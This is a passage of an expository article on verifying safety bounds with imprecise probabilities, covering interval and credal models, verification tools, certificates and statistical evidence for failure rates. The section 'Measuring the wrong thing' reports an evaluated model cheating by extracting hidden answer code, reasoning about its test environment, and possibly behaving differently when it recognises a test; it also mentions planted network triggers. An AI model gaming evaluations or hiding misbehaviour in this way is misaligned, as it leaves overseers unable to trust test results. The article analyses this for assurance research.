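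In the s-rectangular case, the guarantee can also depend on whether nature sees the controller's latest action. In one of their examples, a single unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9 affects two actions in opposite ways. If nature sees the action before choosing the probability, it can hold the expected reward down to 55. If it must choose without seeing the action, the controller can secure 75 by tossing a fair coin between the two actions, since whatever hurts one helps the other. A verifier that assumes nature can't see the action when it can would overstate the guarantee.

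Wiesemann and others worked out what it costs to evaluate a given policy when the unknowns are static and later rewards count for less:

| Set of distributions | (s, a)-rectangular | s-rectangular | Not rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| convex | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| not convex | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

*Polynomial time* means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Dropping rectangularity therefore moves verification from polynomial time to NP-hard, and recent work tends to keep the assumption. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), for instance, covers systems in which several agents act at once, but only with (s, a)-rectangular sets that have finitely many corners.

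A verifier can always ignore the sharing and accept a looser bound, which for the gate means 0.84 instead of 0.5. It can recover much of the lost precision by splitting the range of p into [0.3, 0.5], [0.5, 0.7] and [0.7, 0.9], then letting p vary freely within each piece. The upper bounds are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.48. A single fixed p must lie in one of the pieces, so the probability of harm is at most 0.6 and the device passes. With six pieces of width 0.1, the bound falls to 0.55. *Parameter lifting*, which Suilen and colleagues list among the common techniques for models with shared parameters, works along these lines. The number of pieces multiplies with each extra shared unknown, so splitting the ranges of ten unknowns three ways each gives 59,049 combinations.

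One advantage of static uncertainty is that a controller can learn about it. In a *multi-environment* model, one of finitely many environments is the true one throughout. The best policy may then depend on the whole history, because earlier results are evidence about which environment the controller is in. Finding such a policy can be very hard, but verifying an existing controller against 20 candidate environments takes only 20 ordinary runs.

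### How hard the calculations are

An *interval Markov chain* is an interval model in which no actions remain to be chosen. It is (s, a)-rectangular and its sets are convex, so it belongs to the easy category. The same is true of richer convex sets, and a linear program can replace the repeated updates. The program looks for the smallest numbers V(s) that satisfy

```
V(s)  ≥  Σ p(s′) · V(s′)      for every p in P(s)
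```

at each harmless state, with V equal to 1 wherever harm has occurred. There are infinitely many distributions p, but duality replaces them with a few extra variables, as it did for natural extension. Puggelli and others used duality in this way in 2013 to check properties written in a temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the pump reaches harm with probability at most 0.1".

This works when the verifier treats every unresolved choice as adversarial, including any left to the controller. If the controller must instead choose well against nature, the problem again includes a minimum over actions. Iyengar noted that the natural linear program then becomes a non-convex problem, so designers use robust value iteration or a related method that improves a policy in rounds.

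*Parametric* models let several transitions depend on one unknown number, as the gate does. A common task is to find parameter values that make a specification hold under every policy. Suilen and colleagues report that, for policies without memory or randomness, this is NP-complete for any fixed number of parameters. If the number of parameters is unlimited, the task is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is a reasonable measure of how much harder sharing parameters can make verification, since sharing produces such polynomials, of which 2p(1 − p) is about the simplest.

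*Credal networks* are diagrams of variables that influence one another, with a credal set for each variable given the values of the variables it depends on. They generalise Bayesian networks, in which each of those sets has one member. Computing updated probabilities is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, so it is NP-hard for credal networks too. For programs in Imp, Liell-Cock and Staton cite a result that computing exact bounds is *#P-hard* in general, which means at least as hard as counting how many settings of some yes-or-no variables make a logical formula true. Chance alone is also enough to make this problem hard, because if a fair coin sets each variable, the count equals the probability that the formula is true multiplied by the number of possible settings.

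Interval models can be verified in time polynomial in the number of states, but a program with 40 yes-or-no variables can have about a trillion states. Much of the practical work in verification goes into avoiding having to list them all.

Within a given list of states, an adversary that reacts is easier to handle than one that commits in advance, because the verifier can find the worst reaction to each state separately. If the adversary must make one choice for many states, the verifier has to weigh the consequences in all of them together. Gürtler and Kaminski compare this with the *marginal MAP* problem in machine learning, which is to find the setting of some variables that makes an event most likely when the others are random. A noDice program can express that problem by making every worst-case choice at the start, but this removes some of the structure that keeps noDice fast. To handle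 a noDice program, a marginal MAP solver would need a separate variable for every situation in which a choice might arise, and there can be exponentially many.

### Three ways to compute bounds in Imp

Imp first turns a program into *binary decision diagrams*, one for each possible result. Each diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the coins and unknowns, and paths merge when they lead to the same remaining questions. To compute a probability, the library works up from the bottom and takes a weighted average at each question. Each coin comes with a weight, but someone has to choose the weight for each unknown, and Liell-Cock and Staton offer three ways to do so.

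*Exact enumeration* sets each unknown to true or false and repeats the calculation for every combination. With k unknowns, this takes 2^k passes over the diagrams and gives the exact bounds.

*Gradient search* starts every unknown at a weight of 1/2. Each pass computes the probability of harm and how fast it changes with each weight, so the search can keep moving the weights in the direction that increases that probability.

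*Interval arithmetic* assigns the range [0, 1] to both answers for each unknown and carries ranges through the calculation. It takes one pass and always gives a sound bound, but the bound can be much wider than necessary. In the earlier program with one unknown, the gamble of 10 on green against blue has an expected value of exactly 0. Interval arithmetic gives green and blue each a probability between 0 and 1/2 and combines the two ranges as if they were unrelated, so it returns [−5, 5].

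Interval arithmetic also does not enforce the requirement that the weights for "true" and "false" add up to 1. If an unknown determines which of two fair coins a program tosses, the probability of heads is 1/2 either way. Interval arithmetic gives each coin a contribution between 0 and 1/2, adds these, and reports a range from 0 to 1.

Liell-Cock and Staton test the methods on an Ellsberg urn with N colours. The first colour has probability 1/N, and a chain of N − 2 unknowns divides the rest among the other colours. With 15 colours, enumeration needs 8,192 passes, while interval arithmetic still needs one. Gradient search runs a fixed number of passes, but it stayed accurate only up to nine colours. A likely reason is that each added unknown halves the last colour's probability at the starting point, and halves its slope too, so the search has a weaker slope to follow.

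| Method | Passes for k unknowns | Result | Can it show that a system passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 2^k | the exact bound | yes |
| Gradient search | a number set in advance | a probability that some setting achieves | no |
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | a sound bound, perhaps loose | yes, if the loose bound is within the limit |

A search that has stopped improving can be mistaken for a proof, as an example for the middle row shows. Suppose a fault occurs with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and causes harm exactly when two unknowns have the same value. The search starts with both weights at 1/2, where changing either weight alone doesn't affect the probability of harm. It therefore stops at once with 0.75 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁴. But if both unknowns are true, the probability of harm is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the system should fail verification.

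Restarting from random weights would solve this case, and Liell-Cock and Staton recommend it as the standard remedy. If the search finds a violation, anyone can confirm it with a single pass at the weights found, but no number of restarts can show that every setting is safe. It therefore makes sense to run the search first, which may reject a bad system quickly, and to use one of the other methods to approve a good one.

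### Measurements of noDice

noDice also builds decision diagrams, which keep its Markov decision process small. Gürtler and Kaminski compared it with Storm, an established tool for checking probabilistic models, on a laptop-class processor with 32 GB of memory. Storm received a direct encoding of each problem. The table shows the largest version of several of their tests, and for the logic problem the version in which half of the variables are unknown.

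| Test | noDice | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle on a runway, 45 positions | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
| collecting 10 coupons from unknown bowls | 7.4 s | 25.9 s |
| diagnosis network Hepar2, some causes unknown | 0.3 s | 23.9 s |
| logic problem with 40 variables, 20 of them unknown | 19.6 s | no answer in 20 minutes |
| packets forwarded through a network, 10,000 rounds | 67 s | 0.08 s |
| exchange of signed contracts, size 500 | 234 s | 0.3 s |
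| monitoring network Alarm, some causes unknown | 162 s | 5.2 s |

For the runway problem, Storm's model has about a million states and noDice's has about 2,200. Gürtler and Kaminski think noDice does best when a problem has many variables, because it can merge situations that behave alike. The packet problem needs only two variables, the packet's status and the number of rounds left, so there is little to merge and building the diagram is wasted effort. The Alarm network doesn't fit this explanation, and they don't offer another.

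noDice spends nearly all of its time building the diagrams. The number of unknowns hardly affects that step. The logic problem takes between 19.5 and 19.7 seconds whether none, some or all of its 40 variables are unknown. Enumeration in Imp would need about a million passes for 20 unknowns and about a trillion for 40. However, noDice lets an unknown depend on earlier coin tosses, so the two tools do not always solve the same problem.

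The size of a decision diagram depends heavily on the order of its variables, and tools for ordinary probability often search for a better order. In noDice, the diagram has to follow the order of the program, because moving an unknown past a coin would change what the adversary knows when choosing its value, as in the guessing game. Imp can reorder the variables freely because each pass fixes all the unknowns beforehand.

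Both sets of measurements come from the people who built the tools, and both tools are prototypes. noDice also computes its answers only to within 10⁻⁶. That error can be up to 1 per cent of a 10⁻⁴ limit, so a careful verifier would add 10⁻⁶ to the result before comparing it with the limit.

### Tools for interval models

Suilen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that general support for robust models was still limited. PRISM and Storm, the two best-known probabilistic model checkers, both handled basic interval models. PRISM's support was slightly more advanced, while Storm was stronger on parametric models. In 2026, *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* still names these two as tools that implement robust value iteration.

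All states can be updated at the same time, which suits graphics processors. In *IntervalMDP.jl*, Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) present a Julia package that uses this parallelism, and report that it takes substantially less time and memory than existing tools on a set of examples. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) go beyond intervals to distance balls and general sets with finitely many corners. Their method gives the precision of its answer at any point in the calculation, so a user who stops early still knows how far off the answer might be.

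Suilen and colleagues explain that these methods often assume a move is possible either under every distribution in the set or under none. An interval that starts at zero, such as [0, 0.01] for a safeguard's failure, breaks this assumption. The problem is clearest for expected times. If a machine retries until it succeeds and its success probability could be 0, it may never finish, whereas any positive lower limit gives a finite expected number of tries. There are ways around the problem for interval models, but users have to check that their tool applies one.

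Interval models are also useful when the probabilities are not in doubt. Temperatures and positions vary continuously, so a finite model has to group them into cells. The probability of moving to another cell then depends on where the system is in its current cell. If each interval contains the probabilities for every point in the cell, a bound for the interval model also holds for the original system. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* uses interval models this way. This is one way to handle continuous quantities, which noDice and Imp lack.

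### Certificates for every distribution in a set

A verifier's answer is only as reliable as its software. Robust value iteration approaches the worst-case probability of harm from below, so stopping too early understates the risk. If the pump in its degraded mode causes harm with probability between 0 and 0.05 and otherwise returns to normal operation, the first three rounds give 0.1, 0.11 and 0.129 for the upper probability of harm starting from normal operation. The true value is about 0.136. With a limit of 0.13, a tool that stopped after the third round would pass a pump that should fail.

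A certificate avoids this by giving numbers that anyone can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for ordinary Markov decision processes. To prove an upper bound on the probability of harm, the certificate lists a number x(s) for every state s. The checker runs one round of value iteration on these numbers. If none of them increases, each x(s) is at least the true probability of harm from s.

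Chatterjee and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but the argument carries over to rectangular credal sets. At each harmless state, the checker has to confirm that

```
x(s)  ≥  max { Σ p(s′) · x(s′)  :  p ∈ P(s) }
```

and that x is 1 wherever harm has occurred. For the pump, a certificate might claim 0.14 for normal operation and 0.2 for the degraded mode:

```
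normal:      0.7 · 0  +  0.2 · 0.2  +  0.1 · 1   =  0.14     ≤  0.14
degraded:    0.95 · 0.14  +  0.05 · 1            =  0.183    ≤  0.2
```

Both inequalities hold, so the upper probability of harm from normal operation is at most 0.14. One round is enough because the bound follows by induction on the number of steps, n. For n = 0, the worst probability of harm within n steps is 1 where harm has already occurred and 0 elsewhere, so it can't exceed x. If it doesn't exceed x for some n, the inequality guarantees the same for n + 1. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, even if the distribution changes at each step and depends on everything that has happened.

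The certificate's numbers don't have to be exact (the true values here are about 0.136 and 0.179), but rounding them up isn't always safe. Raising the degraded mode's number to 0.3, which is still a true upper bound, would push the first line to 0.16 and make the certificate invalid. Chatterjee and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary computer arithmetic, where small rounding errors usually violate the inequalities. They got many more valid certificates by rounding consistently in the safe direction, and their checker uses exact fractions.

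They proved the method correct in the proof checker Isabelle/HOL and generated a certificate checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce the certificates and used them to confirm the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. Failed checks revealed bugs in their own code. This is close to the division of labour that Dalrymple asked for.

For credal sets, the checker also has to find the maximum in each inequality. With intervals, it can sort the next states, as before. For other sets with finitely many corners, the certificate can list the corners, or include the multipliers from the dual linear program so that the checker only has to substitute them. As with natural extension, the checker must confirm that no set is empty. For the pump, the lower ends add up to 0.76 and the upper ends to 1.2, so some distribution fits between them.

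A safety case needs only one list of numbers, x(s), but this is not enough to show that a system fails, because the verifier must then prove that some adversary reaches harm often enough. If a state leads only back to itself, any x(s) equals its own average, including 1, even though harm never happens there. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second list, which counts the steps to the target and proves that the adversary makes progress.

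Conditioning at first seems to rule out such local checks, since the adversary's best choice in one part of a noDice program can depend on the rest. Proposing the bound in advance restores them. To show that harm has probability at most λ given the evidence, give every run that fits the evidence a score of 1 − λ if harm occurs and −λ if not, and every other run a score of 0. The bound holds if the highest expected score is at most 0 and the evidence is possible. In the earlier program, where the adversary chose between A and B after tails, take λ = 0.72:

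```
heads:      0.75 − 0.72               =   0.03
tails, A:   0.5  · (0.5  − 0.72)      =  −0.11
tails, B:   0.05 · (0.05 − 0.72)      =  −0.0335

highest expected score:   0.5 · 0.03  +  0.5 · (−0.0335)  =  −0.00175
```

The adversary now prefers B after looking only at the tails branch, and the negative total proves the bound of 0.72. The true value is about 0.717. With λ = 0.71 the total is positive, so the bound of 0.71 fails.

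A certificate of this local kind cannot use the fact that an unknown is the same in several states. For the gate with one fixed p, it cannot prove a bound below 0.84. Splitting the interval helps here too. One certificate for each of the three pieces, plus a check that the pieces cover the whole interval, proves the bound of 0.6.

Named unknowns need the same treatment. For the gamble on green and blue, splitting on the single unknown and using interval arithmetic gives exactly 0 in each half, instead of [−5, 5]. The certificate is a tree of these splits with a short calculation at the end of every branch. A few splits may be enough if the system is well within its limit, but the tree may need all 2^k branches if the system is close to the limit and all k unknowns interact. By contrast, a certificate for an adversary that reacts needs only one number per state.

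## Where the bounds come from and whether they are narrow enough to use

Suppose an engineer puts a safeguard's failure probability between 0 and 0.01. If the true value is 0.02, a proof that uses this interval can be free of errors and still reach a false conclusion. A wider interval is more likely to contain the true value, but it also raises the upper probability of harm, and an interval from 0 to 1 is usually too wide to prove anything. The engineer therefore needs evidence for an interval that contains the true value and is narrow enough for the system to pass.

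### What 3,000 successful tests show

Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p per trial, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. Statisticians therefore report 0.001 as the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. That sounds low, but a system with this rate will probably fail at least once in 1,000 independent uses:

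```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000  =  0.63
```

To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 uses below 10⁻⁴, the rate per use must be at most about 10⁻⁷. Showing this with the same method takes 30 million trials without a failure.

The 95 per cent describes the testing procedure. Among systems with a failure rate above 0.001, at most 5 per cent would get through 3,000 trials without a failure. A credal set that allows only rates from 0 to 0.001 is a stronger claim, because it rules out any higher rate. Turning the confidence interval into a credal set drops the 5 per cent, so the verifier's conclusion should state the confidence level, as in "with 95 per cent confidence, the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁴". Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.99 per cent takes only about three times as many trials (9,200 instead of 3,000), whereas lowering the bound on the rate by a factor of ten always takes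 ten times as many.

Whatever a system's failure rate, the probability that it passes all 3,000 trials and then fails at least once in the next 1,000 uses is at most 10.5 per cent, and this guarantee needs no confidence level. The probability is low because very unreliable systems rarely pass and very reliable ones rarely fail afterwards. This limits how often a regulator will approve a system that goes on to fail, but the proportion of approved systems that fail can be much higher. If developers submitted only systems with a failure rate of 0.001, one in 20 would pass, and each of those would have a 63 per cent chance of failing in the next 1,000 uses.

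To draw conclusions about a system that has passed a test, an assessor needs some prior opinion about its failure rate. A credal set that contains every possible prior doesn't work, because no run of successes can lower its upper bound on the failure rate, as with the component that had two candidate models.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop, Strigini and others who study software reliability have developed a compromise called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴". Many priors fit this statement, and together they form a credal set. The assessor then updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

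Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Their assessor has confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε for its rate of fatal accidents per mile, and wants to show that the rate is at most a less demanding limit p. After n miles without a fatality, the lowest confidence that any of the priors gives is

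```
θ(1 − ε)ⁿ  /  [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]
```

Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal barely does so, and any car that exceeds the limit is just over it. A car just over the limit is harder to expose by testing than one far over it.

Zhao and colleagues set p at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate for human drivers in 2013, and ε at a hundredth of that. The table compares their results with those of the classical method, which a well-known RAND Corporation study used. The right-hand column gives the results of the same formulas for a limit of 0.001 and a goal of 10⁻⁴.

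| Method, for 95% confidence | Miles without a fatality, to match human drivers | Uses without a failure, to show a rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 2,995 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% sure of the goal beforehand | 69 million | 830 |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% sure of the goal beforehand | 476 million | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of confidence have different meanings, though people use both to make the same decisions. The middle row needs fewer miles only because of the prior. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is already at least 90 per cent sure that it is as safe, and the 69 million miles only raise this to 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. For a large neural network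 without such a backup, it is much harder to say what would justify the 90 per cent. No amount of driving supports a claim stricter than ε, because the stated beliefs give no reason to favour rates below it.

It can be hard to see how much a single fully specified prior contributes to a result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares a uniform prior, under which every failure rate is equally likely, with a credal set of priors that assign the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of failure rate: below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The priors in the set can spread the probability differently within each range. The aim is to show that a program has a 99 per cent probability of handling its next 46 tasks without failing.

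| Failures during testing | Total tests needed, uniform prior | Total tests needed, worst prior in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

If no failures occur, the uniform prior requires a tenth as many tests. The whole difference comes from details within the three ranges that may not have been based on any evidence.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad call conservatism "relative, not absolute", since a prior that is conservative about the next 46 tasks need not be conservative about the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question always gives an optimistic answer. An assessor who wants bounds on several quantities therefore has to keep the whole credal set, as with the three-horse race.

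### After a failure or an update

Observed failures greatly increase the evidence that conservative methods require. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim that a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers after 43 fatalities. The classical method requires about 5 billion miles of driving to support the claim, while their conservative method requires 79 billion even with the strong prior.

A single failure can make the bound useless. Suppose an assessor says only that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ with probability 0.9. One prior that fits this gives probability 0.9 to a rate of exactly zero and the rest to a rate close to 1. A failure rules out the zero rate, so under this prior the program is then almost certain to fail again, however many successes came before. Salako and Muhammad answer the complaint that this is too cautious by noting that the assessor's stated beliefs allow it. The remedy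 is to find evidence that the program is very reliable but not perfect, and to add it to the constraints.

Software updates also make test evidence less useful. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which recommends conservative Bayesian inference for road tests, counts a test as evidence only for the software version tested. Zhao and colleagues try to carry some of the evidence over to the next version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and its maker then installs new software. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99 per cent certain needs another 19 million, and one who is 80 per cent certain needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the original version needed, because the assessor was 90 per cent confident that the old software met the engineering goal and has no such belief about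 the new one. Developers of AI models update them often, so much of their test evidence may become out of date before they have collected enough of it.

### Records that leave something out

Test logs often omit details that matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. If it never fails, a log that doesn't distinguish these errors supports the same conclusions as one that does.

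After one failure, a log that records the type of error can lead to a very different conclusion from one that doesn't. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who ignores the type of error needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, while one who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion. If the assessor's prior beliefs allow a good monitor never to make that type of error, no finite number is enough, because the error may prove that the monitor is not a good one. Ignoring the type made the assessment far too optimistic, although it had seemed a neutral choice. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor with a coarse log can avoid overconfidence by calculating the confidence for every combination of errors that fits the log and reporting the lowest.

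Salako and Muhammad also examine the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If conditions persist, a monitor can work perfectly through a long spell of easy driving and still fail often in other conditions. They let the assessor put some weight on this possibility. The lowest justified confidence then rises with the number of successes at first, but later falls towards zero, because an easy spell becomes a better explanation for a very long perfect run than a reliable monitor does. More data of the same kind can't fix this, so the assessor needs tests under varied conditions or an independent reason to believe that conditions don't persist.

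### Learning a whole model from data

An interval Markov decision process may need thousands of probability intervals. Engineers can estimate them by trying each action in each state many times and counting what happens next. If they observe N tries, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives an interval around the observed frequency with half-width

```
√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )
```

where δ is the largest allowed chance that the interval misses the true probability. For all the intervals to be right at once with 95 per cent confidence, their values of δ must add up to at most 0.05.

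With 10,000 tries and a single interval, the half-width is 0.014. With 1,000 intervals it is 0.023, so learning a large model makes each interval only about 1.7 times as wide. Rare harms are harder to bound tightly enough. If a harmful transition never occurs in 10,000 tries, its upper bound with 1,000 intervals is still about 0.001, and lowering that to 10⁻⁴ takes about 99,000 harm-free tries of that one action in that one state. A system that takes 1,000 such actions in a row can then still have an upper probability of harm of nearly 10 per cent.

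A verifier can run robust value iteration on the learned intervals, and the resulting bound has the same 95 per cent confidence as the intervals. The bound also assumes that the model's states record everything relevant, which counting doesn't test. If the pump in the earlier example wears out but the model has no state for wear, the counts average over new and worn pumps. A badly worn pump's probability of causing harm may then lie well outside the interval.

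When a system has too many states to count, a neural network can predict the probabilities instead. One way to get an interval is to train several networks and report their lowest and highest predictions. Another is to prompt a language model for one, such as "1 to 5 per cent". Neither method ensures that the interval contains the true probability. Networks trained on the same data can all be wrong about a kind of accident missing from that data, and if their predictions agree closely, the interval will be narrow where it should be wide. Such intervals are also hard to check, because each case shows only whether harm occurred, not how probable it was. A successful check on many cases supports the intervals on average over similar cases, but a proof needs a bound that holds in every situation.

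### The worst case over plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to derive a credal set from a Bayesian learner. They describe a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member sees. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe, but one absurd theory could then block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore consult only the members whose theories remain plausible given the data.

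The learner ranks its theories by posterior probability, meaning their probability after the evidence so far. A theory stays in the plausible set if its own posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound on harm is the highest probability that any theory in the set gives. Here is a hypothetical case with four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Largest α that keeps it in the set |
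|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

With α at 0.1, only A and B remain and the bound is 0.001. The bound rises to 0.05 when α is 0.05 and to 0.9 when α is 0.01. The Bayesian average is 0.022, which is higher than the bound of 0.001, so a worst case over too small a set can be less cautious than an ordinary average.

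Bengio and colleagues prove that, if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, since that theory produced the data. This version does not require independent observations. If observations are independent and the theories all differ, a simpler rule eventually works, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues do not say how much data this takes.

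The guarantee can require a very small α. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million and the designer wants 99 per cent certainty, α must be below 10⁻⁸, and almost any theory that the data have not strongly ruled out will stay in the set. If the true theory had a prior of zero, the guarantee does not hold. This is the realizability problem that motivates infra-Bayesianism, and Bengio and colleagues say that handling theories that describe only part of the world is an open problem.

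The experiment shows how the choice of α affects deaths and reward. An agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 rounds. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion kills the agent and ends the run. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of exploding is too high. Over 10,000 runs, a small α made the guardrail block nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent died often. For arms that exploded half the time, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Risk also accumulates over rounds, so an agent that takes an action with a 10 per cent risk of death in each of 25 rounds has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

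*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a simpler way to allow for a faulty world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million leaves a chance of failure of up to 0.1 per cent, ten times the limit in Dalrymple's formula. Staying within that limit of 10⁻⁴ requires an ε of about 10⁻⁷, the same rate that took 30 million tests to establish, and leaves no room for risk inside the model. The formula shows how accurate a model must be, but someone still has to find evidence for ε.

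### Measuring the wrong thing

All these methods assume that people can tell a success from a failure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

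| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The interval in the top row contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for the limited number of tasks but takes the scoring rule as given, and the choice of rule changed the answer by a factor of more than 20. METR regards none of the figures as a robust measurement. A credal set could treat the scoring rule as another unknown, but the range would then run from 5 hours to at least 11,400 hours, too wide to guide most decisions. Deciding what the number is for would be more useful. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried may want to count cheating as a sign of ability, while someone deciding whether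 to trust it with honest work would not.

A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a system never fails in tests that it recognises, and it mistakes only one test in 100 for real use. Then only 30 of 3,000 successful tests provide evidence about real use, and the upper confidence bound on the failure rate there rises from 0.001 to 0.095. If nobody can show that the system mistook any of the tests for real use, the bound is 1. In a language with named unknowns, the modeller would have to give the failure rates in tests and in real use different names, and data about one would then place no limit on the other.

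*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives this as a reason to prefer proofs based on a model of the world over tests alone, and adds that someone could plant a trigger in a neural network and make it cryptographically hard to find. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, but was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Good test results would then be ambiguous, like the monitor's extremely long perfect run.

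### Can anyone bound a model of the real world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. A proof covers symbols, and most of the risk lies in the step from symbols to the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing software, but the check did not cover the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

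Dickson also thinks the threats people most worry about are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, simulating a single very simple cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of what they could do. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of its starting state, and a recent map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

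A commenter on the essay objects that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The commenter argues that nobody needs to simulate a body to show that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain listed pathogens. The objection holds for listed pathogens, because that question is mostly about the machine and its software. But such a proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

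*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives several replies. A world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. It can describe people by a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which one they will choose. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. An AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, which suggests that accurate models are possible.

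The last reply is the least convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every way that things could go wrong, while a plan needs to work in only one way. An AI may also make its predictions with a network that no human can audit. The reply about sets of behaviours is much better, and imprecise probability helps most here, because a set can contain the true behaviour without anyone knowing its details. But the difficulty is then to justify a narrow enough set. If the model lets every driver swerve at any moment, the upper probability of a crash is 1 and no self-driving car passes. Ruling out such behaviour, or limiting how often it happens, takes the kind of evidence that this section has found hard to get.

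Dickson accepts that formal models can give rough estimates of failure rates, and objects mainly to calling those estimates guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also supports formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods, but says that many papers "substantially over-claim". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials and accept statistical bounds with a stated confidence, so the comparison supports a weaker standard than the proof suggested by the talk's title.

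### Certification so far

No AI developer appears to have published a proof that a frontier model's upper probability of harm, over a credal set, is below a stated limit. Dickson wrote in 2024 that no engineered system deployed in the physical world had a formal guarantee of the kind some advocates describe. The nearest practical work concerns narrower systems. Conservative Bayesian inference was developed around systems such as nuclear protection software, where a failure is a clear event and the program performs one function. In their 2026 study of the car monitor, Salako and Muhammad use targets that they call illustrative and have not derived from the accident rates of whole vehicles.

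METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, without bounding any probability. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
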